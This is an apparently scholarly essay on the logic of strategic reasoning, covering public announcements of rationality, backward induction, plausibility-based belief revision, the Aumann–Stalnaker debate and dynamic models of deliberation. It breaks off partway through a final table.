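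Cooperative rationality can hurt a player who adopts it. In the game with outcomes x, y, z and u, it deletes A's safe option x, because both players prefer z. But it allows E to stop at y, since no later outcome gives E more than the 5 E gets there. If the players then announce ordinary rationality until nothing changes, only y is left, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 that x would have given.

A promise can solve this kind of problem more directly. In another of van Benthem's examples, A can stop, which gives A 1 and E 0, or let E move. E can then either take 100 and leave A nothing, or give both players 99. Under backward induction, A stops. If E promises not to take the 100, the promise works like a public announcement that deletes that outcome, and both get 99. Unlike a statement of rationality, the promise names a particular action, but the players also need a reason to believe it, such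 as a large fine for breaking it.

### Hidden moves, endless games and short sight

The method as described assumes that players see every earlier move. Van Benthem considers a game where A secretly chooses a or b, and E then chooses c or d. E wins if A chose a and E chooses d, or if A chose b and E chooses c. E knows that either c or d will win but does not know which.

E cannot tell the position after a from the position after b, so E cannot follow a plan that requires different moves at the two. Game theorists therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same move at all positions a player cannot tell apart, and no uniform strategy guarantees E a win. If we tested each position separately, the winning move d would dominate c after a, and c would dominate d after b. The announcement would then delete both of E's losing moves, and E would wrongly appear certain to win.

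For these cases, game theory uses sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is optimal at every stage given what that player believes about earlier moves. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) treats it as the right form of backward induction for games with imperfect information, although the paper's proofs require a stricter concept. An equivalent process of announcements would have to account for what players learn from each other's moves. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant give an example in which E may learn something about A's intentions from A's move, but they leave open how to solve it.

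An infinite tree may have no last move to start from. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant point out that the recursion from the end of the tree is then lost, but that announcements can continue through infinite stages and the fixed-point definition still makes sense. The choice of definition also starts to matter. Suppose one player can stop at any turn n and receive n, but receives 0 for never stopping. If we compare only end positions, going on always dominates stopping, since every later stop pays more. One announcement then deletes every end position and leaves only the endless play, which pays 0.

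Some reasoning about endless games runs forwards instead. If E has no strategy to force a certain result, A can keep the game in positions where E still has none. On E's turn, no move leads to a position where E has such a strategy. On A's turn, at least one move leaves E without one, because otherwise E would have had one already. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant ask how their analysis could be extended to games like this, where the outcomes are whole infinite plays.

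Players may not be able to see to the end of even a finite tree. Liu's *Preference at First Sight* (2016) studies backward induction within the part of the tree visible at each turn. In one example, Alice chooses left or right twice and ranks the results, from best to worst, as right-right, left-left, right-left and left-right. If she first sees only left-right and right-left, she goes right, then discovers right-right and gets her favourite result. If she also sees left-left at the start, she goes left and gets her second choice. Seeing more of the tree can therefore lead to a worse result if part of it remains hidden.

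### Is there a simple logic of best action?

People often want to reason about their best moves without going through the procedure that finds them. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant therefore propose a modal logic with operators for possible moves, preferences and best moves, where the best moves are those that backward induction keeps. They ask whether this logic has a complete set of axioms on finite trees, and whether an algorithm can decide which of its sentences are always true.

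They already have the main law that connects the three notions:

(turnᵢ ∧ ⟨best⟩[best*](end → p)) → [move]⟨best*⟩(end ∧ ⟨prefᵢ⟩p).

Here best* stands for any number of best moves in a row, and ⟨prefᵢ⟩p means that some position where p holds is at least as good for player i as the current one. Suppose it is i's turn, and after one of i's best moves, best play leads only to end positions where p holds. Then, by the law, best play after any other move by i can lead to an end position that is no better for i than some end position where p holds.

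Bonanno and Dégremont report in *Logic and Game Theory* that, in games where no player is indifferent between any two end positions, a strategy satisfies a close relative of this law exactly when it is the backward induction strategy, so the related law is enough to identify the solution. Identifying the best moves in each tree, however, is a different task from listing every general law about them.

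Van Benthem and Gheerbrant suspect that the logic may be undecidable. The law links moves and preferences in a grid-like pattern, which might be enough to encode a tiling problem, as in Miller and Moss's proofs. Similar links between moves and knowledge make some logics of players with perfect memory undecidable. Assuming rationality might therefore make the logic of players' behaviour harder to handle, even though it is supposed to make that behaviour predictable.

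In 2012, van Benthem still described a complete axiomatization as unknown, and suggested that it would need further laws about which action is best under a given condition. No solution seems to have appeared by late 2026, though there are results for related systems. *Reasoning About Games* (Fitting 2011) proves the usual conclusion about the Centipede in a logic that combines actions and knowledge. Fitting uses basic statements to express which move is the best that a player knows of, and assumes as an axiom that rational players who know this make that move. But the axioms for a game mention its particular players and moves, so one cannot replace their basic statements with arbitrary sentences. This makes completeness and decidability difficult to establish, but Fitting's proofs do not need either property.

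*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (2025) comes closer to what van Benthem and Gheerbrant asked for. It studies games in which players move simultaneously at each step, and adds operators for what a group can achieve by choosing rational strategies, meaning undominated ones. It gives a complete set of axioms for the single-step version, and determines how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. But its players do not have to reason about what the others will choose, so its notion of rationality is more like a single announcement than like the limit that defines "best" in backward induction.

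## Replacing knowledge with beliefs that can be revised

In the earlier tree, A can stop and get 1 or let E choose between taking 100, which leaves A nothing, and giving both players 99. Repeated announcements of rationality eliminate every outcome except the one in which A stops. If A lets E choose anyway, E is at a position that the model no longer contains, so E has no worlds left to reason with. Yet A's reason for stopping was what E would do there.

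An agent who deletes worlds also cannot recover them after an error. Van Benthem and colleagues report a result from learning theory, which studies how someone can find the right hypothesis from a stream of evidence. If the evidence is free of errors, deleting worlds can reproduce any method of learning, given a suitable initial ranking of the hypotheses. If the evidence may contain a finite number of errors, a method that only reorders the hypotheses can still do this, but deletion cannot, because one false report may remove the true hypothesis for good.

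Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, distinguishes two kinds of information that players have in a game. They know the rules and the moves already made, and nothing they learn could make them give up this knowledge. They are less certain that the other players are rational, and even of what they themselves would do at positions they have not reached. Announcements that delete worlds treat both kinds alike, so logicians separate them by ranking the worlds that a player has not ruled out.

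### Worlds in order of plausibility

A plausibility model is an epistemic model in which each player also ranks the worlds by plausibility. The ranking compares any two worlds that the player cannot tell apart, and it allows ties. Every non-empty set of such worlds must have at least one most plausible member.

Players believe whatever is true at all the most plausible worlds. Conditional belief works in the same way after a supposition. Writing Bel for belief, because B already stands for best responses:

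M, w ⊨ Belᵢ(φ | ψ) if and only if φ is true at all the most plausible ψ-worlds among those that i cannot tell apart from w.

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false, because the player may rank the actual world low in plausibility. A player knows φ exactly when the player believes φ conditional on every ψ.

Players with the same beliefs can have different conditional beliefs. In a coordination game that Pacuit uses, A chooses between u and d, and E chooses between l and r. Both players get 3 at (u, l), 1 at (d, r) and 0 otherwise, and both expect (u, l). Say that A would still expect l on the supposition that A plays d, but E would expect d on the supposition that E plays r. Then A treats the two choices as independent and E treats them as connected, although they expect the same outcome.

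A conditional belief describes how things were before the player learned anything. Before the citizen of Rome answers him, the soldier can believe, conditional on this being the road, that this is the road and he does not know it. Once the citizen tells him that it is the road, he can no longer believe both parts of that sentence. For plain facts, however, a conditional belief is the same as what the player would believe after learning the condition.

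A plausibility upgrade changes the ranking of worlds without deleting any. Radical upgrade with φ moves all φ-worlds above all other worlds and keeps the old order within each group. Conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top and keeps the old order among the rest. After either upgrade, a player who has not ruled out φ believes it, provided φ is a plain fact.

Pacuit compares ways of revising beliefs with a story about someone who sees a strange animal in a forest. A guidebook suggests that it is a bird, a closer look shows that it is red, and then an expert says that it is not a bird. Suppose the person starts with all four combinations of bird or non-bird and red or non-red equally plausible, and makes a conservative upgrade each time. After the guidebook, red and non-red birds tie at the top, with red and non-red non-birds tied below them. Seeing the colour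 moves only the red birds to the top. The expert's remark then moves all the non-birds to the top, still tied, so the person no longer believes that the animal is red, although the expert did not mention its colour. If the person had seen the colour before reading the guidebook, they would still believe that the animal is red. With radical upgrades, the belief survives in either order, because seeing the colour also moves red non-birds above the other non-birds.

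### Solving a tree with two upgrades

Van Benthem and Gheerbrant solve the tree with the 99s again, this time by radical upgrade. The worlds are now the tree's three endings: x, where A stops; y, where E takes 100; and z, where both get 99. At first the players consider no ending more plausible than another.

The players no longer announce that nobody has made a dominated move. They upgrade with the statement that nobody makes a move that is dominated in beliefs. One move dominates another in this sense if its most plausible endings are all better for the mover than all the most plausible endings of the other. The players then rank every ending of the better move above every ending of the worse one. (Strictly, this is a radical upgrade within the part of the tree below the position where the two moves compete.)

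| Upgrade | Comparison | Ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | x, y and z unranked |
| 1 | At E's turn, y gives E 100 and z gives E 99 | y above z |
| 2 | At A's turn, x gives A 1, and y, now the most plausible ending if E chooses, gives A 0 | x above y above z |

At the start, stopping does not dominate letting E choose, because z would give A 99. The first upgrade makes z less plausible than y, so A no longer relies on z. A third upgrade changes nothing. The players now have common belief that A will stop and that both are rational, and the model still contains all three endings.

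If A does let E choose, both players see this and delete x. They still rank y above z, so both expect E to take the 100. The ranking therefore contains E's plan as well as A's, whereas the model left by deletion contains only A's move.

Van Benthem and Gheerbrant prove that this works for every finite tree. After k upgrades, the moves that lead to the most plausible endings at each position are exactly those still active after k rounds of the cautious version of backward induction. Comparisons depend only on the most plausible endings, so making a dominated move's endings less plausible affects later comparisons just as deleting the move would.

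Some rankings of the endings don't correspond to any plan of play. Suppose one move leads to x or z and another to y or u. No selection of moves produces the ranking x, y, z, u, because it mixes the results of the two moves. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant therefore require that, whenever a player chooses between two moves, every ending reachable by one must rank at least as high as every ending reachable by the other. They credit the idea of treating strategies as rankings to Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper, who used it in their account of backward induction.

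### The backward induction paradox

Upgrades give players something to believe after a surprise. Whether they should believe it is harder to say. Pacuit uses this tree:

| Turn | Player | Stop | Go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A 1, E 1 | Turn 2 |
| 2 | E | A 0, E 3 | Turn 3 |
| 3 | A | A 5, E 2 | A 4, E 4 |

By backward induction, A would stop at turn 3 to get 5 instead of 4. E would therefore stop at turn 2 to get 3 instead of 2, so A stops at turn 1 to get 1 instead of 0.

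Now suppose A goes on at turn 1. E believed A was rational and so expected A to stop. Van Benthem and colleagues list several conclusions that someone in E's place might draw. A may have slipped and will be rational from now on. A may be inviting E to go on and intend to reward E for doing so. Or A may be an automaton that always tends to go on. If E thinks A slipped, E stops and gets 3. If E expects a reward or takes A for an automaton, E goes on in the hope of getting 4.

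A may foresee this. If E reacts to the surprise by going on, A can take 5 at turn 3 instead of stopping at once for 1. A move that looked irrational can therefore benefit A because E takes it as evidence of irrationality. The backward induction paradox is that the argument for stopping at turn 1 relies on rational play at turns 2 and 3, which the players reach only if A goes on at turn 1.

E does not face this problem in the tree with the 99s, because A moves only once. E has no later move by A to predict and takes the 100 regardless of why A moved. The problem grows in longer games, because a player may have continued the game many times before the other has to predict that player's next move.

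### Why Aumann and Stalnaker disagree

Aumann's theorem of 1995 derives the backward induction outcome from common knowledge of rationality. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that it does not follow. Both require players to be rational even at positions that they never reach, but they use different information to judge what a player would do there. A small tree brings out the difference:

| Turn | Player | Stop | Go on |
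|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A 2, E 2 | Turn 2 |
| 2 | E | A 1, E 1 | Turn 3 |
| 3 | A | A 0, E 0 | A 3, E 3 |

Under backward induction, both players go on at every turn, and each gets 3. But suppose it is common knowledge that A stops at turn 1, that E would stop at turn 2, and that A would go on at turn 3.

On Aumann's approach, E's plan is irrational. E knows that A would go on at turn 3, and therefore that stopping at turn 2 would give E a payoff of 1, while going on would give 3. So rationality is not common knowledge, and the case is not a counterexample to the theorem.

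Stalnaker's approach starts from what E would believe if the players reached turn 2. E would have seen A make a move that E was certain A would not make. E might conclude that A makes mistakes and expect another one at turn 3, which would leave E with 0. It would then be rational for E to stop and take 1. A knows that E would react like this, so A is right to stop at turn 1 and take 2. Both players are rational at every position and this is common knowledge, but they do not reach the backward induction outcome.

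Aumann and Stalnaker therefore disagree about players' knowledge of the future. Aumann keeps what players know about one another's plans fixed, even when considering positions that contradict those plans. Stalnaker lets players revise their beliefs when such a position arises, which makes sense only if they never had unshakeable knowledge of later moves.

### Belief in rationality that survives surprises

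In *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* (2009), Baltag, Smets and Zvesper accept Stalnaker's assumption, which they call the epistemic openness of the future, and still recover the backward induction outcome. The players know the tree and the moves already made, but no player knows in advance that any particular ending will not occur.

In Pacuit's presentation, the worlds are the endings of the tree, and a position amounts to the statement that play will finish at one of the endings still reachable from it. Playing the game is a series of public announcements, each stating that the players have reached a certain position. These announcements do delete worlds, because past moves cannot be undone. A player's strategy is a set of conditional beliefs. For instance, in the tree with 5 and 4 at turn 3, A plans to stop at turn 3 if A believes, conditional on reaching that turn, that the game will end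 with 5 for A.

The main innovation is a notion of rationality that concerns only present and future moves. Players are dynamically rational if they choose, now and later, no move that they believe to be worse than another. If A goes on at turn 1 while believing that E will then stop, "A is rational" is false at that moment. Once the players reach turn 2, the same sentence concerns only A's move at turn 3 and may be true. E can therefore learn that A was irrational and still consistently believe that A is rational. *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* compares this with the Muddy Children, whose statements about what they know also change truth value as they learn.

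The other ingredient is stable belief, which is belief that survives every truthful announcement. A player stably believes a plain fact if she believes it conditional on every truth. Stable belief in dynamic rationality depends instead on what she believes after the announcement, because the statement that a player is rational then covers fewer moves.

Pacuit writes the theorem in symbols. With C for common knowledge, CBel for common belief and [!] for "after any truthful announcement", it is

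C(structure of the game ∧ open future ∧ [!]CBel(rationality)) → CBel(backward induction outcome).

If it is common knowledge among the players that the game has this structure, that the future is open, and that common belief in rationality will survive whatever they learn, then they have common belief in the backward induction outcome. If they are in fact rational, they also reach that outcome.

If play reached turn 3 in the tree with 5 and 4 at the end, the players would still believe that A is rational, so they would expect A to take 5. If play reached turn 2, E would expect this and plan to stop for 3. At turn 1, A believes that E would still be rational at turn 2 and would still believe that A is rational, so A expects to get 0 by going on, and stops.

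The argument depends on the future being open. If A stops at once, "we have reached turn 3" is false at the actual world, so a condition on truthful announcements there does not cover it. But the model contains worlds where the announcement is true, because no player has ruled out the endings after turn 3. The players have common knowledge that belief in rationality is stable, so it is stable at those worlds too, and this determines what they believe conditional on reaching turn 3.

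The condition is weaker than Aumann's, since players need not know that anyone is rational. It also removes the apparent circularity, because believing in a player's future rationality no longer contradicts having seen that player make a bad move. But the players must be what Pacuit calls incurably optimistic. If A goes on fifty times in a long game when backward induction recommended stopping each time, E must still expect A to stop at the next opportunity. The theorem establishes that such optimism is coherent and leads to backward induction, but not that E has good reason for it.

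### Modelling how players revise

Van Benthem and colleagues regard stable belief as a milder form of stubbornness, and group it with the more common defence that a surprising move is only an isolated mistake. They prefer to include the players' revision policies explicitly in the model. A policy determines what a player believes after seeing something that contradicts their earlier beliefs. E's three explanations for A's unexpected move correspond to three policies, and each leads to a prediction about turn 3.

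They acknowledge that their solution by upgrades contains a hidden policy for revising beliefs. In the tree with 5 and 4 at the end, repeated upgrades rank the endings by plausibility, from A's stop at turn 1 down to the ending with 4 each. When the players reach turn 2, they drop the first ending and keep the order of the rest, so they expect E to stop and, if E goes on, expect A to take 5. The players in effect treat A's first move as a slip that reveals nothing about A.

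Plausibility models do not have to follow this policy. For the same tree, Pacuit gives a model in which both players at first expect A to stop at turn 1, but E, on reaching turn 2, believes that play will continue to turn 3. The model represents this reaction only through E's plausibility ranking. To represent E's reason for it, such as the suspicion that A is an automaton, the model would need worlds that also differ in what kind of player A is.

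Under this approach, the tree and the payoffs no longer determine a solution. A should go on at turn 1 if E takes A for an automaton, but stop if E thinks A slipped. Predicting play therefore requires knowing how the players respond to surprises. The notion of stable belief identifies an assumption that is enough for backward induction, but it doesn't determine how players respond.

Differences between players matter even without surprises. Van Benthem and colleagues describe a couple, Cobb and Mal, who stand on a window ledge and disagree about whether they are dreaming. Cobb knows that they are not. They keep announcing the same two opinions, and Mal learns more each round about what Cobb believes, until she changes her mind. In general, people who start from the same plausibility ranking and repeatedly announce whether they believe something eventually either all believe it or all do not.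 But this can fail if they revise their beliefs by different rules.

### Whether upgrades settle down

Repeated deletion has to stop in a finite model, because there are only finitely many worlds to delete. An upgrade reorders the worlds without deleting any, so the players may return to an earlier ranking and repeat the same cycle forever. Contradictory information can easily cause this. For example, a player who alternates between upgrading with p and with "not p" will keep changing their mind about p. Baltag and Smets showed in 2009 that it can also happen when the players repeatedly upgrade with a single sentence that is true every time.

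Pacuit gives an example that uses conservative upgrade. There are three worlds, r, d and n, each named after the one fact that holds there, and r is the actual world. The player ranks d first, n second and r last. The repeated sentence is "r is true, or d is true and you don't believe it, or d is false and you believe it."

At first the player believes d, so the sentence is true at r and n. Conservative upgrade lifts n, the more plausible of the two, to the top. The player now believes n instead of d, so the sentence is true at r and d, and the next upgrade lifts d back to the top. The player alternates between these two false beliefs forever and never believes r, although every upgrade used a true sentence.

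By contrast, every series of truthful radical upgrades eventually stabilizes all non-conditional beliefs, according to a theorem by Baltag and Smets that van Benthem and colleagues report.

For a finite model, one can see why from the set of worlds that a player ranks at least as high as the actual one. A truthful radical upgrade moves every world where the sentence is false below the actual world and keeps the order among the rest. Worlds can leave the set but never join it, so it eventually stops shrinking. After that, each new sentence is true throughout the set, so the order inside it stays the same. The player's most plausible worlds always belong to the set, so they stay the same too. In the example with r, d and n, the first radical upgrade would lift r above d, the second would lift it above n, and the player would believe r from then on.

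Conditional beliefs can still keep changing forever, because they can depend on worlds less plausible than the actual one. Van Benthem and colleagues show this with three worlds, r, q and p, ranked from most to least plausible, where r is again actual. The sentence is "r is true; or p is true and, supposing r false, you would believe q; or q is true and, supposing r false, you would believe p."

| Ranking | Belief if r is false | Sentence true at | Ranking after radical upgrade |
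|---|---|---|---|
| r, q, p | q | r and p | r, p, q |
| r, p, q | p | r and q | r, q, p |

The player believes r throughout, but what the player would believe on learning that r is false changes with every upgrade.

This is a serious gap for games, because a plausibility model represents the players' plans as conditional beliefs. Two players could settle on the belief that A stops at turn 1 while their beliefs about what would happen at turn 2 kept changing. The theorem also requires each sentence to be true, and a statement of rationality is false if the players are not rational. So the theorem alone does not guarantee that deliberation about a tree ends with a strategy for every position. Deliberation does end this way in van Benthem and Gheerbrant's procedure, because the upgrades follow the rounds of backward induction, which come to an end in a finite tree.

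### Weak dominance without an end

Pacuit and Olivier Roy study this kind of deliberation in general. At each stage, the players work out which of their actions are acceptable given their current beliefs, then revise those beliefs in light of the result. A solution is a state where repeating these steps changes nothing. Whether the players reach one depends on their standard for acceptable actions and on how they revise their beliefs.

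When players find several actions acceptable, they can suspend judgement through an upgrade that Pacuit and Roy introduce. It moves the most plausible worlds for each acceptable combination of actions to the top of the plausibility ordering and ranks them all equally.

Pacuit applies it to this game, in which players reject weakly dominated actions:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| u | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 0 |
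| d | A 1, E 0 | A 0, E 1 |

As in Hillas and Samet's game, deletion removes A's d, then E's R, and leaves (u, L). If the players upgrade instead, starting with all four profiles equally plausible, they never finish:

| Stage | Most plausible profiles | Acceptable for A | Acceptable for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four | u | L, R |
| 1 | (u, L), (u, R) | u | L |
| 2 | (u, L) | u, d | L |
| 3 | (u, L), (d, L) | u, d | L, R |
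| 4 | All four | u | L, R |

At stage 2 the players believe they have found the solution. But A now expects E to play L, and u and d give A the same payoff against L, so A no longer has a reason to reject d. At stage 3 E therefore takes both u and d seriously. R is the better reply to d, so R becomes acceptable again. This restores the initial ranking, and the cycle repeats.

Deletion hides this problem because d is no longer available when the reason for rejecting it disappears. The same problem arose in the logic of fixed points, where the formula for weak dominance alternated between two sets until a special rule prevented worlds from coming back. Players who revise beliefs have no such rule. A standard that is not monotone can make the result depend on who speaks first when worlds are deleted, and can prevent any result when players use upgrades instead.

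A monotone standard, such as the global version of strict dominance or best response, rules out such cycles in a finite game. The first upgrade either shrinks the set of profiles that the players find most plausible or leaves it unchanged. By monotonicity, a rejected action never becomes acceptable again, so later upgrades cannot return a profile to the set. The set eventually stabilises at the profiles that deletion would have left.

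Another solution is to keep weak dominance but have players remember their reasons. Pacuit sketches the opening steps of a version with radical upgrades. If the players upgrade with "A plays u" and then with "E plays L", they rank the profiles, from most to least plausible, as (u, L), (d, L), (u, R), (d, R). If A looks only at the most plausible profile, A again sees no difference between u and d. But if A uses the less plausible profiles to break the tie, the possibility that E plays R still counts against d. A then keeps u, E keeps L, and further upgrades leave (u, L) at the top.

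Such players act on what they believe without treating anything as impossible. Pacuit quotes Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler, who similarly define a rational player as one who "optimizes and also rules nothing out".

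## Judging what the analysis explains about reasoning

A series of announcements may end at a known solution without showing why rational players would reach it. Suppose A and E, in the running game, repeatedly announce, "My action is not the alphabetically last one I have left, unless it is the only one." The first round deletes row f and column c, and the second deletes row e and column b. That leaves (d, a), the game's only equilibrium, after two rounds instead of the four needed when they announce their rationality.

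The rule is absurd, but Apt and Zvesper's theorem on optimality covers it, because the theorem applies whatever standard players use. Every procedure that deletes actions in rounds matches some announcement, even if it is just "my action survives the next round", so finding a matching announcement is not enough to explain how players reason.

An announcement analysis explains more if the players have a reason to reject the actions that their statement rules out. If the statement ruled out actions by alphabetical order, the players would have no such reason, and renaming the actions would change the result. The analysis should also have consequences that were not built into it, such as new outcomes for new statements or effects of the order in which players speak. Finally, the analysis replaces the older assumption that rationality is common knowledge with assumptions about a conversation,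 which should be easier to satisfy.

### Restating a known algorithm

Van Benthem's theorem about WR gives a good reason for deleting strictly dominated actions, since an action that does worse than another in every case is a bad choice. It is less successful at producing new consequences, because van Benthem defined WR to fail exactly in the strictly dominated rows and columns, which builds the agreement with iterated deletion into the definition. He hoped SR would yield a new procedure, but concluded that it amounted to "an existing game-theoretic solution method once more".

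Van Benthem and Gheerbrant show that, on game trees, the announcements match a fixed-point computation stage by stage. They raise the objection themselves, granting that the deliberation may be just a way of "conversationalizing" that computation. They reply that definitions with the same results can still differ in what they suggest.

One suggestion comes from the Muddy Children. In a brief remark, van Benthem proposes that players could announce their worries instead of their rationality: "My action might turn out well, or badly." In symbols, this is ⟨i⟩Bᵢ ∧ ⟨i⟩¬Bᵢ. In the running game, joint announcements of it go as follows:

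| Round | Where the worry is false | Reason | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column c | c is never a best response | 6 |
| 2 | Row f | f was a best response only to c | 4 |
| 3 | Everywhere | E knows that a is best, or that b is not | 0 |

The first two rounds are the same as when the players announce rationality. In the third, at (d, a), E can no longer express the worry, because a is now best against both of A's remaining actions. If E says so, this eliminates column b, and A then knows that d is best. The usual elimination passes through the same four profiles, but it doesn't show when E's hope becomes knowledge.

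Weak dominance provides better evidence that the analysis does more than rename older theorems. In Hillas and Samet's game, announcements that start from the full table end at (U, L). But A can also play D in the two-world model described earlier, where both players' rationality is common knowledge. The consequences of common knowledge of rationality can therefore depend on whether the players acquired it through announcements starting from the full table. A theorem about a fixed model cannot capture this dependence, or the effect of which player announces first.

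### Is common knowledge produced or assumed?

Van Benthem and Gheerbrant describe common knowledge of rationality as "not assumed, but produced by the logic". The running game showed that this is right if the players make their announcements aloud.

But the conversation is meant to be virtual, between players whose minds "proceed in harmony" without communicating. In the Muddy Children puzzle, by contrast, the father's remark has an effect only because all the children hear it together. If each child instead silently rehearsed the sentence "at least one of us is dirty", no world would disappear, because nobody would learn anything about what the others know.

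The same problem arises in the running game. A public announcement makes the chain of beliefs in Binmore's passage unnecessary, but players who rehearse privately need it again. By rehearsing, they can work out what their beliefs about one another imply for their actions, but they must already have those beliefs.

This game doesn't require full common knowledge, since a chain as long as the elimination is enough. But even a short chain may be mistaken. Suppose the players have chosen (f, a). If they make their announcements aloud, A falls silent after the first round. WR then fails only in row f, so E can infer from the silence that A is playing f. In a private rehearsal, E can't hear A stop. E assumes that A continues, so E deletes row f and becomes certain, wrongly, that A is not playing f.

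For a rehearsal to work like an announcement, the players must start with the same payoff table, including each other's rankings, and with no profile ruled out. They must rehearse the same statement. In the game that separated SR from WR, a player who rehearses SR concludes that the outcome will be (e, b), while one who rehearses WR rules out nothing. If the statement is not monotone, the players may also have to agree on a schedule. Each must also trust the other to be rational and to carry out the same steps.

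The players also have no choice about what to say. *What will they say?* (2010), a paper on public announcement games, drops this restriction and studies which truthful announcements self-interested agents would or should choose, since the outcome of an exchange of information depends on that choice. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, each player would like to be the first to announce where they are going.

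So instead of assuming common knowledge of rationality, the analysis assumes that the players share a procedure and have enough trust that everyone is following it. People who have learned a game together may meet this condition, but for strangers it seems hardly easier to meet than the old one, because they have had no chance to settle on a procedure.

### Players who adjust probabilities

Pacuit (2015), in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, compares van Benthem's approach with two other accounts of deliberation. In one, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, players begin undecided, with a probability for each of their own actions. They adjust these probabilities until the probabilities stop changing, without deleting anything.

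In each round, a player works out the expected payoff EU(s) of every action s, using the opponent's current probabilities. The player's status quo, SQ, is the average of these expected payoffs, weighted by the player's own probabilities. Actions that do better than the status quo then become more likely. Skyrms allows any rule that "seeks the good", which means that it raises the probability of an action only if that action beats the status quo, and raises the total probability of all the actions that do. One such rule, called Nash dynamics, is

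p′(s) = (k·p(s) + cov(s)) / (k + the sum of cov(t) over all actions t),

where cov(s) is EU(s) − SQ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The number k measures caution: the higher it is, the more slowly the player moves.

Skyrms proved that when such players stop adjusting, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Repeated announcement of SR often leaves many more possibilities open. But Skyrms also assumes more, since his players' initial probabilities and the rule they use to adjust them are common knowledge. Each player can therefore reproduce the other's calculations, so the probabilities remain common knowledge in every round.

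### Players who can remain undecided

The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden let players postpone judgement. In each round, a player accepts an action if it has the highest expected payoff under every probability that the player still allows, and rejects it if it doesn't have the highest expected payoff under any of them. Other actions stay undecided. From then on, players allow only probabilities that give the opponent's accepted actions some chance and the rejected ones none.

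Pacuit illustrates the procedure with one of their games:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| u | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 1 |
| m | A 0, E 0 | A 1, E 0 |
| n | A 2, E 0 | A 0, E 0 |
| d | A 0, E 2 | A 0, E 0 |

In the first round, E accepts l, which is never worse than r, and A rejects d. Without d, E's two actions always give E the same payoff, so E now accepts r as well. A must still allow for l and therefore rejects m, which could equal u only if r were certain. The procedure stops there. A prefers n if l is more likely than r, and u if l is less likely, but has no basis for assigning probabilities to l and r.

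E's two actions and A's two remaining actions are left over for different reasons. E can pick either l or r and be right, whereas one of A's actions may be a mistake and A cannot tell which. An announcement limit does not show this difference, because it contains all four simply as actions that were not deleted.

### One game, three accounts

Pacuit compares the three accounts on the game in which players who upgraded their beliefs never reached a result:

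| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| u | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 0 |
| d | A 1, E 0 | A 0, E 1 |

Announcing weak rationality (WR) or strong rationality (SR) deletes nothing, because d is as good as u against L, and R is the best response to d. Announcing that players avoid weakly dominated actions leaves only (u, L), as before.

Under Cubitt and Sugden's procedure, A accepts u at once, since u has the highest expected payoff whatever A believes. A cannot reject d, because d would be just as good as u if A were certain that E would play L. E must now give u some probability, but L is the better choice only if u is at least as likely as d. So d, L and R are neither accepted nor rejected, and the procedure ends after one round. It never relies on a reason that later disappears, but it leaves E's choice between L and R open.

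Suppose Skyrms's players start by giving each action a probability of one half and use Nash dynamics with k = 1. At first, A's expected payoff is 1 from u and 0.5 from d, so the probability of u rises to 0.6, while E is indifferent between L and R. In the next round, E's expected payoff is 0.6 from L and 0.4 from R, so E begins to favour L. As L becomes more likely, A gains less by avoiding d, and A's adjustments get smaller. After a hundred rounds, d still has a probability of about 0.11, which keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it.

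In this game, the players are in equilibrium whenever E plays L and A plays u with a probability of at least one half. Pacuit finds only two equilibria, (u, L) and the one where A plays u and d with equal probability while E plays L, and concludes that any rule that seeks the good will almost always lead to (u, L). But the rule affects which equilibrium the players approach. Another rule that seeks the good, provided every action starts with a positive probability, is to multiply each action's probability by its expected payoff divided by the status quo. From the same starting point, this rule makes L almost certain within six rounds. By then A has hardly any reason to avoid d, whose probability settles at about 0.13.

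| Account | Result |
|---|---|
| Announcing WR or SR | All four profiles stay |
| Announcing that one avoids weakly dominated actions | (u, L) |
| Upgrading beliefs with suspended judgement | The players cycle |
| Cubitt and Sugden | A accepts u; everything else is undecided |
| Skyrms, Nash dynamics | The players approach (u, L) ever more slowly |
| Skyrms, multiplying by relative payoff | E settles on L, while A keeps d at about 0.13 |

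The upgrades cycled because A's reason for preferring u disappears once L is certain, and the accounts disagree because they respond differently to this difficulty. Skyrms's players lose the reason gradually, and how much probability d keeps depends on how fast E decides. Cubitt and Sugden's players never come to rely on that reason.

### How many rounds people carry out

All three accounts describe ideal reasoners. Experimenters often use a guessing game to test how far people reason. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. With more than two players, guesses above 66.67 are weakly dominated, because two thirds of an average can never be higher than that. Once everyone has excluded those guesses, the same is true of guesses above 44.44, and so on, so only 0 survives all the finite rounds.

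People usually guess far more than 0. Researchers classify their guesses by level, starting from the assumption that a player who does not think about the others guesses 50 on average. A level 1 player responds to that average by guessing 33.33, a level 2 player responds to level 1, and so on. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), which uses the game to compare language models with people, puts the most common human guesses at levels 1 and 2.

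| Step | Highest guess left by deletion | Guess at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.67 | 33.33 |
| 2 | 44.44 | 22.22 |
| 3 | 29.63 | 14.81 |

The paper derives the levels from iterated elimination, but the levels and the rounds of elimination start from different numbers. A guess of 33.33 survives two rounds of elimination, and a guess of 22.22 survives three. An observer who counts eliminations would therefore think that someone who took one step from 50 had carried out two.

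What people say while they decide is more informative. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) uses messages between team-mates to identify levels. Level-1 players multiply the guess they expect by two thirds without realising that others will do the same, while level-2 players do realise this. In one example, a player expects everybody to respond to a guess of 60 with 40, and so proposes two thirds of 40, or about 27. On its own, that number would fall between levels 1 and 2.

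Turn-taking games allow a closer comparison with announcements. Take this one, in which A moves first:

| Turn | Player | Stop | Go on |
|---|---|---|---|
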